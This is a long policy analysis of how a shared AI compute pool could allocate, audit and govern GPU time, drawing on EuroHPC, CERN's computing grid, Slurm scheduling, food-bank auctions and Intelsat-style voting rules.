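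Technical experts then check whether the group's software can run properly on LUMI. Scientific reviewers judge the proposal on three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality and efficiency of the plan. According to EuroHPC JU (2025), an Access Resource Committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals and recommends which should get computing time. The Governing Board approves the final list.

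A successful group has twelve months to use its hours, after which the rules depend partly on the host. IZUM, which runs the Vega supercomputer in Slovenia, gives users one month to copy their data and accepts no new jobs during that time, according to IZUM's *EuroHPC Access*. The group must also send EuroHPC a final report within three months, and a project leader who doesn't risks disqualification.

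EuroHPC has eight access tracks. The table's award sizes, and its decision times for the three industrial AI tracks, come from IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025). The other decision times are the 2026 figures published by IT4Innovations.

| Track | Size of award | Time to decision | Basis of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry: Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2 working days | Technical check, first come, first served |
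| AI industry: Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days | Technical check, first come, first served |
| AI industry: Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 2 weeks after deadline | Expert panel on innovation and impact |
| Benchmark | 200–2,500 node-hours | 3 weeks | Technical check |
| Development | 800–4,500 node-hours | 3 weeks | Technical check |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 1 month after deadline | Peer review |
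| Regular | 20,000–1.8 million node-hours | 4 months after deadline | Peer review |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000–3 million node-hours | 6 months after deadline | Peer review |

EuroHPC doesn't always meet these times. In its 2025 timetable for Regular Access, it promised time on the machines within four months, but it scheduled decisions on the September round for the end of February, almost six months after the deadline and two weeks after the projects were supposed to start. The 2026 record is mixed. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* dates the board's approval of a Regular round to 27 July, just inside four months if it was the March round. The approval of an Extreme Scale round appeared on 17 November, more than six months after the spring deadline.

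The gaps between deadlines add to the wait. A team that just missed the Extreme Scale deadline in early May had to wait until 19 October to apply and may not get a decision until April 2027, nearly a year after it was ready. If the leading AI systems keep doubling in performance every nine months, they will be about two and a half times as fast by then.

EuroHPC JU (2026) describes the Regular and Extreme Scale calls as "highly competitive" but does not appear to publish success rates. The capacity on offer gives some idea of how many projects can succeed. IT4Innovations' 2025 presentation lists 527,040 node-hours on the GPU section of JUPITER, with a minimum request of 25,000 and a maximum of 220,000. Two projects granted the maximum would leave room for only three more at the minimum. On the GPU section of Spain's MareNostrum 5, a single project could ask for all 100,000 node-hours available.

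### Where to spend the reviewers

Reviewing a small request takes nearly as much work as reviewing a large one, so EuroHPC skips scientific review for its smallest awards. IT4Innovations adopted a more unusual rule for its own computing time because rising demand had forced it to cut everyone's awards sharply.

Two independent reviewers score each of the largest requests. The smallest requests, which together make up 10 per cent of the capacity requested, get only a technical check and receive the average score of the reviewed projects. If five teams ask for 900,000 hours each and fifty ask for 10,000 each, the fifty small requests add up to exactly 10 per cent. The centre then needs ten reviews instead of 110 and still examines 90 per cent of the hours requested.

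The rule gives a poor small project the same score as a good one. Applicants could also split a large project into small ones to avoid review, so a pool that copied the rule would have to add up requests from the same team.

IT4Innovations then combines the review with the team's record:

final score = ½ × (review score ÷ 30 + publications per project) × utilisation

The centre calculates the ratio of publications to projects over three years and caps it at one. Utilisation is roughly the fraction of past awards that the team used. The centre goes down the ranking and gives each project everything it asked for until capacity runs out. A project that needs two kinds of resource can get nothing if only one is short.

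The formula can rank a team above one that the reviewers scored higher. Suppose one team gets 28 points out of 30, but has published two papers from its last five projects and used 60 per cent of its hours. Its final score is 0.40. A second team gets 18 points, but it published a paper from every project and used 95 per cent of its hours, so its final score is 0.76. This ranking may be sensible, since hours given to the first team have often gone to waste. But the formula penalises risky research and rewards teams for running jobs they don't need.

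### What a points formula hides

An AI pool would have to weigh more purposes than a scientific computing centre does. Members will want it to support excellent science, work with wide public benefit, AI safety research, newcomers who need practice, and companies that might bring in tax revenue or fees. An obvious way to choose projects is to score each one on these criteria and add up the points.

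Here are three invented projects, scored from 0 to 10.

| Project | Merit | Public benefit | Safety research | Training new users | Commercial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model | 9 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Tests for dangerous AI behaviour | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Start-up's model for a minority language | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

If merit counts for 40 per cent, public benefit for 30 and the other three criteria for 10 each, the climate model wins with 6.6 points. With equal weights, the start-up wins with 5.8. If merit and safety research count for 30 per cent each, public benefit for 20 and the other two for 10 each, the safety project wins with 6.5. The reviewers' scores are the same in all three cases, so whoever sets the weights decides which project wins, even though the final ranking looks like a scientific judgement.

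The total also doesn't reflect how much compute a project needs, so a project that scores 6.6 and needs 10 million GPU-hours ranks above ten projects that score 6 and need a million each. It doesn't show disagreement between reviewers either, because scores of 15 and 3 produce the same total as two scores of 9.

Some scales also give proposals credit for grants already won. On one used by IT4Innovations, a proposal linked to an EU or other international research grant gets 4 or 5 points for scientific readiness, while one without a peer-reviewed grant gets 0 to 4. On this criterion, a proposal without a grant can at best tie with the lowest-scoring internationally funded one. The rule saves reviewers from repeating another panel's work, but that panel was deciding whether to fund the research and may not have considered whether it needed a supercomputer.

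Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), EU-funded research projects that apply for AI-for-science time pass without further evaluation and have priority. The same applies to winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for start-ups, when they apply for industrial time.

A pool can avoid some of these comparisons by giving each purpose its own budget of hours. EuroHPC reserves up to 30 per cent of the EU's computing time for industrial AI projects and up to 25 per cent for AI in science, so a start-up never competes directly with a climate-modelling project. Members would still argue about the size of the budgets, but they can do so openly and before they know which projects will apply. Safety research probably needs its own budget, because it tends to score poorly on commercial return and its benefits go to everybody, including non-members.

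### Strategic and emergency awards

Some projects receive computing time without competing for it. The 2021 regulation by the Council of the European Union requires EuroHPC's board to write special rules for projects that are strategic for the EU. In October 2026 the board endorsed the choice of Destination Earth, an EU programme that simulates weather and climate, to receive computing time in 2027 and 2028. Destination Earth has to run every day, so reapplying every six months would be impractical.

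The emergency rule is stronger, as it requires EuroHPC's executive director to give direct access, when the EU asks, to initiatives that the EU considers essential for health, climate or other emergency services, for crisis management, or for its security and defence. The regulation does not cap the hours and leaves the detailed conditions to the board. Both rules are in force.

An illustrative rule might let the director start an emergency job the same day, but only from the common reserve, for at most fourteen days, and with a published explanation afterwards. In the 60,000-chip pool, 5,000 chips for fourteen days would use 1.7 million GPU-hours, or about 0.4 per cent of a year's supply. Any member government could claim that its project was strategic, but strategic awards are less urgent and can wait for a vote. They should also have an end date, or they will gradually use up the reserve.

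### Commercial use and free access for small firms

Commercial use can take up at most 20 per cent of the EU's computing time. On a machine like LUMI, where the EU owns half the time, that is 10 per cent of the total. EuroHPC spends the fees from commercial use on its own running costs.

Small and medium-sized firms pay nothing for innovation work, so their hours don't count as commercial. The OECD describes this as an in-kind subsidy that replaces what start-ups would spend on commercial cloud services. At the illustrative pool's average cost of about €2.10 per GPU-hour, a Playground award is worth around €10,500 and the largest Large Scale award about €5 million.

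The EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. An AI developer with 200 employees, little revenue and a billion euros from investors could therefore qualify, depending on who owns it. The 2026 amendment also lets "scale-ups", companies that have outgrown the start-up stage, use the EU's time on the gigafactories for free. A pool could limit each firm's free hours and charge the full price above the limit.

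Under the same amendment, EU-funded research projects will have reserved capacity and scheduling priority on the gigafactories. If one group of users takes far more time than its demand justifies, the board must correct the imbalance. The board must also monitor how the EU's time on the older supercomputers is divided among countries, and it may offer extra training where users lack the skills to compete.

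### One large training run or many small jobs

The example training run's 7.2 million GPU-hours would be enough for 1,440 Playground awards. Even after a panel approves both kinds of project, they are hard to schedule on the same machine, because the large run needs all its 10,000 chips at once.

Most shared supercomputers run a fair-share queue, in which the software favours users who have recently had less than their share. Slurm, a widely used scheduling program, originally calculated a priority factor of

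F = 2^(−U/S)

where S is a user's share of the machine and U is its share of recent use. A member with a 10 per cent share that has used nothing gets a factor of 1. If it has used 10 per cent, the factor is 0.5, and if it has used 20 per cent, 0.25. By default Slurm counts week-old use at half its value, so members recover their priority quickly.

A fair-share queue on its own may never start the large run, because small jobs can take chips as they become free, so 10,000 are never free together. Operators deal with this by reserving the chips for a set start date and not giving them any jobs that would still be running on that date.

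Clearing the chips before a run takes time. If jobs last up to 48 hours and end at random, each chip stands idle for an average of 24 hours before the run begins. For 10,000 chips that is 240,000 GPU-hours, worth about €500,000, or 3 per cent of the run. A six-hour limit on jobs would cut the loss to 30,000 GPU-hours, but users with longer jobs would have to save their work and restart. The scheduler can also fill the gaps with short jobs that will finish before the run begins, which is known as backfilling.

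The conflict is more serious in a smaller pool. In the 60,000-chip pool, one such run per quarter would take 6 per cent of the year's hours and never more than a sixth of the chips. In a 12,000-chip pool, each run would occupy most of the chips for a month. A run on all 60,000 chips for ninety days would use 27 per cent of the year's hours and stop everyone else's work. Whether to allow a run of that size is a decision about what the pool is for, so the members should make it instead of leaving it to the scheduler or the review panel.

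### Jobs that need different things

Fair-share queues work best when everyone wants the same resource. A fair division is harder to define when some jobs mainly need processors and others mainly need memory. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes identifying each user's dominant resource, the one of which they take the largest fraction, and equalising those fractions across users.

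Their example has a machine with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. One A task takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. One B task takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is processors. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, the rule requires

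2x/9 = y/3

while the tasks still have to fit on the machine:

x + 3y ≤ 9 and 4x + y ≤ 18

The best solution is x = 3 and y = 2, which gives A two-thirds of the memory and B two-thirds of the processors. If they had split the machine in half, with 4.5 processors and 9 gigabytes each, A could have completed only two whole tasks and B one.

The rule also gives users no reason to exaggerate their needs. If A said that each task needed 6 gigabytes, each would count as a third of the memory, and A would get two tasks instead of three.

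For an AI pool, dominant resource fairness is useful mainly on machines that also run simulations or process large amounts of data. If GPUs are the scarce resource for every job, the method just divides GPUs equally. A pool would also need the weighted version, since its members have unequal entitlements. The method does not factor in whether a job is worth running.

### How far reviewers agree

Peer review is meant to settle which projects deserve time, but reviewers often disagree. The best evidence comes from Patat (2018), *Peer Review under Review*, which analysed about 15,000 requests for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory, graded by more than 500 referees over eight years. When one referee put a proposal in the top quarter, another on the same panel did so only about a third of the time, compared with a quarter by chance. For proposals in the middle of the ranking,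 agreement was hardly better than chance.

Larger panels agree more. Patat estimated that two separate panels of six would agree on about 55 per cent of the top quarter. The figures are based on grades given before the panels met, and astronomers may disagree more or less than people who review computing projects. There seems to be no comparable study of supercomputer time. Still, a centre that relies on two reviewers per project should expect luck to affect its rankings a lot.

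Adding reviewers makes the process slower and more expensive. ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, reduces the expense by requiring applicants to review one another's proposals, normally ten for each one they submit. A compute pool could do the same, although companies would not want competitors to read their plans.

### Lotteries, credits and auctions

If reviewers can't reliably rank the middle of the list, they could accept the clearly best proposals, reject the clearly bad ones and draw lots for the rest. For more than a decade, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants by lottery among proposals that a panel has found to qualify. A partial lottery is quick and gives newcomers the same chance as famous laboratories. But a draw is as likely to pick a project that would waste 5 million GPU-hours as one that needs 10,000, so it suits small and medium awards. Applicants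 may also enter several near-identical proposals unless the pool allows one each.

Under a credit system, each member gets a budget of units and chooses how to spend them, much as ECMWF's members do with their billing units. If prices are fixed, a queue forms whenever everybody wants the same week. Auctions can solve this by letting the price move. In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction at Harvard in which users bid for time on a shared computer with an invented currency called yen. More important projects received more yen.

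Auctioning compute for money would be simple, but it would favour rich members and companies and undo any help the allocation formula gave small ones. An auction with an internal currency avoids that problem, and there is good evidence about one such scheme.

Feeding America is a network of more than 200 food banks that share food from large donors. Until 2005, its headquarters kept the food banks in a queue, ordered by need and by how much food each had already received, and offered each truckload to the one at the front. Headquarters could not know what a food bank already had from local donors, so it often offered food to places that had less use for it than others.

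Since 2005 food banks have bid for truckloads of food with "shares", which they can't exchange for money. Headquarters gives more shares to food banks that serve more poor people. It holds two sealed-bid auctions each working day, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. Each night it redistributes the spent shares among all the food banks according to need. Food banks can save shares, and small ones can borrow or bid jointly.

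*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022), by an economist who helped design the system, estimates that reallocating the food raised its value by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more food per client than large ones, with little nutritional loss. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds in weight. The whole network switched at once, so there was no comparison group, and other things could explain part of the rise in donations. The change in what food banks chose is much more convincing, because it shows directly that headquarters had been guessing wrong.

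A compute pool has the same basic problem, since the operator can't know how badly each member needs chips in a particular week. Suppose the five-member pool issues credits every month in proportion to entitlements, 356 to A and 81 to E. If E saves for five months, it has 405 credits, more than A receives in a month, and can bid for a large block of chips when its researchers are ready. E would get the short period of heavy use that a monthly limit prevents, and other members could use the price to decide when to avoid running jobs.

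Other parts of the scheme carry over less well. Much of Feeding America's gain came from swapping different foods, whereas GPU-hours differ mainly in timing and chip type. Food banks can use one truckload without needing the next, but a training run that gets only 6,000 of the 10,000 chips it needs may be useless. The pool would therefore have to accept bids for whole blocks, which complicates auctions. Food banks also share a mission, while states might bid to delay a rival's project or agree among themselves to keep prices low. Feeding America can measure poverty, which gives it a reasonable basis for handing out currency, but a pool would have to fall back on its allocation formula.

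Credits would therefore work best as a way for members to settle when each uses its hours. They can't be used to judge whether a project deserves time from the common reserve. For that, a pool could use technical checks for small requests, review with a lottery among middle-ranked proposals for medium ones, and a full panel for the few that take most of the hours.

### Conditions on the award

EuroHPC's users normally have to publish what they learn. The 2021 regulation requires an open-science approach from everyone except small firms doing private innovation work. Users also promise to acknowledge EuroHPC in their papers and contribute to public events, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Under the gigafactory rules, the EU may give free computing time to projects that develop open frontier models, and those projects must make the models themselves widely available to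 European public authorities, scientists and businesses.

An AI pool should treat papers and model weights separately, because a release of weights can't be undone if the model turns out to help people build weapons. The founders could require projects to publish their methods and results by default, so that others can check the work, and leave the release of weights to a separate decision.

Prohibited uses are harder to define. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) restricts the AI-optimised supercomputers to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with the EU's values. EU states can refer to their treaties and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but a pool with members on several continents would have no such common text. It would do better with a short list of banned purposes, such as designing biological weapons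 or attacking another member's networks. Members would disagree most over military work and surveillance, so they should settle those rules before buying any chips.

EuroHPC's three review criteria do not mention the danger of the model itself. If a pool wanted a safety review, it could start from the AI Act, which as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision often used for training. At a realistic 40 per cent of that speed, the 7.2 million GPU-hours of the example run amount to

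7.2 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = 1.04 × 10^25

The example run is therefore just over the European threshold. EuroHPC's largest industrial AI award has a third of the hours, so it would be well below the threshold on the same chips. A pool that used this trigger would have to add up the compute from linked runs, since a developer could train a model in several stages under separate awards.

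Someone would then have to judge the risk, and an independent panel with specialists from the government institutes that already test AI models seems the least bad choice. The host's engineers understand the machine but have an interest in keeping it busy. Most scientific reviewers lack security expertise, and member governments might use a safety veto to hold up a competitor. The panel could examine a run before it starts, test the model partway through training, and advise on release at the end. The later checks matter more, since training can reveal abilities that nobody predicted.

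The main objection is delay. This is a real problem, as EuroHPC's six-month decisions show, but much of it is avoidable. If runs above the threshold took half of the 60,000-chip pool's hours, there would be about 33 a year, few enough for a small panel to decide each within two weeks. The panel should do this during the scientific review, because a ten-day wait with 10,000 chips already reserved would cost about €5 million. A two-day pause for testing mid-run would cost about €1 million if no short jobs filled the gap, compared with about €15 million for the whole run. Developers who find this too expensive can rent commercial chips instead, and a pool that charges nothing for its hours can ask more of its users than a cloud company can.

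## How use is measured, audited and published

To know how much computing time each member received, a pool has to count the hours that jobs used, not just the hours it approved, and somebody other than the operator has to be able to check the count. The count also affects payments. Under EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft contract for a mid-range supercomputer in Greece, the EU pays its part of the running costs at a unit price for each hour allocated to it, so a host that overstated those hours could be overpaid.

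### From job log to annual report

Measurement starts with software that writes a record when a job ends. At ECMWF, a short report at the end of each job's output lists the user, the project account, the number of processors, the start and end times and the billing units charged. The centre adds these up daily for each user and account. The record has no field for purpose, so to count the hours spent on safety research, a pool's operators have to rely on each project's application and trust that the team did the work it described.

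In the later steps at EuroHPC, the draft contract provides for a monthly report. The Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation, which is in force, provides for the yearly reports.

| Record | What it contains | Who checks it | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly status report | Share of the machine in use, time available to the EU, outages | The host | EuroHPC's staff | By the 15th of the next month |
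| Host's audit report | Operating costs and users' access time | The host's "certified audit procedure" | Governing Board | By 31 January |
| Annual activity report | Among other things, the time each state effectively used | Governing Board | The public | About mid-year |

The last date is based on EuroHPC JU's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2022* (2023), which came out around June 2023. Someone relying on the public account could wait almost a year and a half to learn about hours used in January. The draft contract gives hosts until 31 March to send the audit report, two months after the legal deadline, though signed contracts may differ. For AI factories, the board approved new model contracts in December 2024, and EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024) lets hosts depart from them only with the board's consent.

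EuroHPC's rules for auditing members' contributions are stricter than those for auditing access time. Outside auditors certify the cost of contributions, but the host sets up the audit procedure for access time, and the regulation does not specify a certifier. EuroHPC can make up for this by inspecting hosts, but the draft contract requires seven days' notice. It also lets a host move its records offline after 90 days, so an auditor who started in January might have to request any records from before October.

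The Council of the European Union's 2026 amendment requires a yearly audit report on the gigafactories, but only for the EU's access time. Each state that helps fund a site agrees its own reporting and audit terms with EuroHPC. A new pool would do better to keep one usage record for the whole machine, because hours missing from one member's total should then appear in another's.

If EuroHPC's board finds that the EU's time is unevenly divided, it can change the time set aside for a type of user or activity, or offer training. Neither remedy moves hours directly from one country to another. The monitoring rule also refers to time "granted", and a country may use far fewer hours than it is granted.

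The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, receives EuroHPC's accounts every year and may inspect its hosts. The court has pointed out that EuroHPC had few staff in 2023, which must limit how many machines they can check. In a May 2024 special report on the EU's AI ambitions, the court criticised vague investment targets and the lack of a full picture of member states' spending. That audit covered investment and coordination, not how supercomputing centres count hours, so it is little help in judging whether EuroHPC's meters are accurate.

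### Pledges and deliveries on CERN's computing grid

The four main experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb) process their data on the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), which links many countries' computing centres. It is the best working example of a pool whose members keep their own machines and promise each other capacity.

The experiments state what computing resources they need. A scrutiny group reviews the requests against the approved physics programme and recommends how much to provide. *Autumn 2023 Report of the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group* (Allton, Christakoglou et al., 2023) lists group members from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Italy, France, Spain, the Nordic countries, Germany, Canada and CERN. After the review, countries pledge capacity for the following year. The deadline for 2027 pledges was 14 September 2026, according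 to WLCG.

The group looks at past use as well as future plans. Its April 2026 session covered each experiment's use in 2025, plans for 2026 and request for 2027, according to the Japanese physics laboratory KEK (2026). It also asked the experiments to monitor processor time wasted by failed jobs. According to WLCG minutes, the spring review led to cuts of around 10 petabytes, mostly in disk storage, for CMS and ALICE, while ATLAS and LHCb kept what they had asked for.

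Centres sometimes install more than their countries pledge. GridPP's *ATLAS update* (2026), from Britain's part of the grid, reports that the disk space deployed for ATLAS across all countries is well above the pledged amount. Britain's pledges to ATLAS for 2026 were about 5 per cent higher than in 2025 for processors, 4 per cent for disk and 20 per cent for tape. CIEMAT, a Spanish research centre, counts about 3.1 billion core-hours of processor time delivered by Spain between 2004 and 2025.

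These records still need interpretation. CERN (2024) reported that the experiments had to adjust the grid's accounting data to measure their use correctly. Pledges can also be political. UniBE (2026), the grid team at the University of Bern, cut its storage pledge to 500 terabytes from April 2026 to draw attention to its funding problems, although it had 2,200 terabytes installed and did not plan to switch them off. A pool therefore needs figures for both pledges and deliveries. Entitlements based on pledges alone would have credited Bern with less than a quarter of the storage it was still running, while delivery figures alone would give no warning when a member was about to run out of money.

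Rising prices are making pledges harder to keep. The Helsinki Institute of Physics (HIP, 2026) reported that the University of Helsinki had abandoned a computer purchase because of price rises linked to AI data centres. WLCG's minutes from mid-2026 record a request for concrete measures to close the gaps between what the experiments need, what countries pledge and what centres install. An AI pool would buy the chips that are driving up those prices.

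According to CIEMAT, the grid's experiments do not accept supercomputer time as pledged capacity unless they can use it like any other site on the grid, because they need a guaranteed share rather than the right to apply for one. The supercomputer in Barcelona can supply them with about a million core-hours a day, but getting such machines to work for the experiments takes a lot of effort from local teams. Without a similar rule, a member of an AI pool could meet its pledge with time on machines that could not run the other members' software.

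### Where the count goes wrong

Most centres, including ECMWF, charge for the processors a job reserves, whether or not it keeps them busy. This is fair, since nobody else can use them in the meantime, but it makes the charge a poor measure of work done. If a team reserves 10,000 chips for thirty days and its training run crashes after twenty, the log shows 7.2 million GPU-hours of use, of which 2.4 million, worth about €5 million, were idle. A pool should therefore record busy hours as well as reserved hours.

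Usage figures can easily exclude downtime. The draft EuroHPC contract sets a target of more than 75 per cent use each month, but doesn't count time spent on maintenance that the host announced at least a week ahead. Suppose a host announces six days of maintenance in a thirty-day month and jobs fill 80 per cent of the other 24 days. The host reports 80 per cent use and meets the target, though jobs filled only 64 per cent of the month. The contract's targets allow no more than seven days of unscheduled outages a year, but set no limit on scheduled maintenance of the supercomputer itself.

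Hours lost to an outage also have to come out of one or more accounts. In the 60,000-chip pool, an eighteen-day outage would cost about 23 million GPU-hours. If members had fixed entitlements in hours and the common reserve got whatever was left, the reserve would shrink from 47 million to 24 million hours while every member received its full share. The pool can reveal this by publishing the percentage of promised hours delivered to each account, including the reserve. The reserve would show 51 per cent and each member 100 per cent.

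Counting different chips as equal also distorts usage figures. CERN's grid has weighted processor hours by benchmark for years but has not yet worked out how to do this for GPUs. Smirnova et al. (2026) report that a GPU benchmark is in development and that no experiment is ready to request or accept GPU pledges. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) reports that EuroHPC awarded 145,161,896 node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. That total appears to count an hour on an ordinary node the same as an hour on a far more powerful GPU node, and it covers the hours awarded, not the hours used.

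Use is hardest to audit when a host controls its own meter. Suppose B hosts the 60,000-chip pool and announces three days of maintenance a month, but runs its own national jobs on 10,000 of the chips during that time. B gains 720,000 GPU-hours a month, or 8.6 million a year. The annual total is worth about €18 million and adds almost 9 per cent to B's entitlement. Checking the job log will not uncover this, because B's staff can leave those jobs out.

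The electricity supplier's meter can show whether a supposedly idle machine was running. Assume that a chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.2 kilowatts when busy and 0.3 when idle. Over three days, an idle machine would use about 1,300 megawatt-hours, but B's would use about 1,940, roughly 50 per cent more. The auditor needs daily readings to spot this because the machine uses some 48,000 megawatt-hours over the whole month. The extra 650 would add little more than 1 per cent to the monthly bill and could be mistaken for the effect of a warm week.

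EuroHPC's auditors are well placed to make this comparison because the same procedure covers both operating costs and access time. The draft contract requires hosts to keep a EuroHPC machine functionally and, as far as possible, physically separate from their national systems. In a new pool, the supplier could send its readings directly to the auditor.

### What to publish

Publishing how the pool is used lets members' parliaments see what they paid for. EGI, a federation of hundreds of computing centres, offers a simple model. Its *CERN Impact Report 2025* (2026) states CERN's membership fee, €86,250 in 2024, and which research communities use the federation most. CERN is even more open about its own grid. The review board's plenary sessions can be followed by video, according to CERN's *Plenary RRB 62nd Meeting* (2026), and the scrutiny group's reports are among CERN's *LHCRRB Public Documents*.

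An AI pool has more information to keep confidential than a physics laboratory does. Anyone who knows a project's chip type and GPU-hours can estimate how much computation went into its model, which a start-up may not want competitors to know. Job logs contain names and show when people work, so they are personal data. Details of a defence project's runs could help an adversary. CERN's computing grid, WLCG, also handles confidential information, and was ready to accept hardware prices from its centres under non-disclosure agreements.

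These concerns are good reasons to withhold some details, but not totals. A pool could publish in three layers. This scheme is illustrative.

| Layer | What it contains | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public totals, every quarter | Hours supplied by each type of chip, downtime, each member's entitlement and use, and use of the reserve by purpose | Everyone |
| Member-level detail, every month | Hours awarded, reserved and busy for each project, with companies under code numbers | Named officials in every member state |
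| Confidential inspection, at any time | Job logs, power readings, users' names and company ownership | Auditors who do not work for the host |

EuroHPC's rules would allow the public layer and already require part of it, since the annual report must give the time each state used. The EU's general law on access to documents also applies to EuroHPC and lets anyone living in the EU request a document, with exceptions for security, privacy and commercial interests. An overriding public interest can defeat the commercial exception, but not the other two. The pool should merge categories with fewer than, say, three users, because if one company used all of E's commercial hours, E's public figure would be that company's figure.

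The member-level layer fits EuroHPC's rules less well. State authorities can get information on research projects that EuroHPC funds, for non-commercial use, but this right does not clearly extend to computing time. EuroHPC must also protect sensitive information whose release could damage its members or participants. Replacing company names with code numbers would help, although officials could often guess which company was training a large model in a small country. The founders should therefore write this layer into the statutes and ban members from passing the data to national firms. Members would probably insist on being told about very large training runs when they start, not a month later.

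EU bodies have stronger inspection rights than member states. The Commission and the Court of Auditors can enter EuroHPC's premises and see whatever their audits require. National audit authorities have that right only for checking their own country's contributions. If Poland suspected Finland's operator of miscounting, Polish auditors could not simply demand the logs. A pool outside the EU could not rely on the Commission and would need its own inspectors, with the right to arrive unannounced.

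### Conflicts of interest

EuroHPC's statutes require its bodies and staff to avoid conflicts of interest. Its board must adopt conflict-of-interest rules for everyone who serves on the board or in EuroHPC's other bodies and groups. Observers and the private members' chairs must also follow the conflict rules. The board's published rules of procedure must include ways to identify conflicts, and EuroHPC posted an amendment to the rules of procedure in September 2025.

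The draft hosting contract also counts "political or national affinity" as a possible conflict of interest. The host must report any such conflict at once, and EuroHPC can end the contract if the host does not fix a serious one within sixty days. Taken literally, the affinity test would be awkward to apply, since most of a host's staff are likely to be citizens of the host country. It makes more sense as a rule that nobody employed by the host state may certify the host's figures.

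Reviewers need similar rules. On CERN's grid, the people who scrutinise requests come largely from countries that pay for the capacity, so they have some reason to resist inflated requests. Reviewers who help to allocate an AI pool's common reserve have a reason to score generously, because a high score can win computing time for their own country. The pool could bar reviewers from judging proposals from their own institution, recent co-authors or any company in which they hold shares. Barring them from all proposals from their own country would be safer but would divide the work unevenly. If A supplied 60 per cent of both proposals and reviewers, each reviewer from the other members would have to read more than twice as many proposals as each reviewer from A.

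The newest problem is that a gigafactory consortium may include the company that supplies its processors. A consortium without a supplier has to choose one by fair and transparent tender, but that rule does not cover a consortium that already has one. The 2026 amendment instead requires "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards" in the hosting agreement, which it does not define. A supplier that part-owns a site gains if the site replaces its chips early, or if the pool's conversion rate overrates the newest chip. At the least, the supplier should have no part in setting that rate, running the benchmarks behind it or deciding when the old chips are worn out.

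## Who decides, and how large contributors can dominate

Many of the rules described so far leave decisions to the members, such as how large the common reserve should be, at what rate old chip hours convert into new ones, and whether one project may take over the whole machine for three months. A member that controls those decisions can take back much of what the allocation formula gives to the others.

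### One state, one vote

The simplest rule gives every member the same vote, as in CERN's Council. Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's budget and Estonia pays 0.17 per cent, but each has one vote out of 25. Some decisions need more than a simple majority. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* lets the Council move the seat away from Geneva only if two-thirds of all the member states agree. The *Council rules of procedure* set the same threshold for granting observer status. Both rules count absent members in the total, so 17 of the 25 would have to vote in favour.

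Equal votes protect small members, but they also let members that pay little reallocate computing time that larger contributors paid for. In the five-member pool, C, D and E together pay 25 per cent of the cost but would hold three of the five votes. They could vote to divide all the members' time equally, which would cut A's entitlement from 35.6 to 18 per cent of the machine while A still paid half the cost. A would foresee this and either refuse to join or insist that a simple majority could not change the allocation formula.

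CERN has kept equal votes for more than seventy years, partly because its members share the physics results and don't compete for machine time. Even so, Germany's doubts about the next collider carried far more weight than its one vote in 25, because the collider would be very hard to build without German money.

### Votes in proportion to money

The satellite organisation Intelsat tied votes to use. Its 1964 interim agreements based estimates of each member's use on international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). Members that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

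The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the vote, and Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them for good.

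The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, were much less favourable to the United States. *Article IX*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's copy of the voting rules, caps any governor's votes at 40 per cent and divides the excess equally among the other governors. A decision of substance needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes. A member with 40 per cent could stop the others from reaching two-thirds, but it needed three allies to block a decision, because with fewer allies the remaining governors could pass it by the second route.

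On procedural questions, each governor had one vote. If they disagreed about whether a question was procedural, the chairman ruled, and two-thirds of the governors present and voting, with one vote each, could overrule him. An AI pool should copy that rule, because it stops a large member from using its weighted vote to decide which questions go to a weighted vote.

The "all but three" rule would need changing. In a five-member pool, "all but three" means two members, so D and E could overrule everyone else while paying a tenth of the cost. "All but one" would work better.

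In the AGI project that Forethought proposes, votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders together 15 per cent, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

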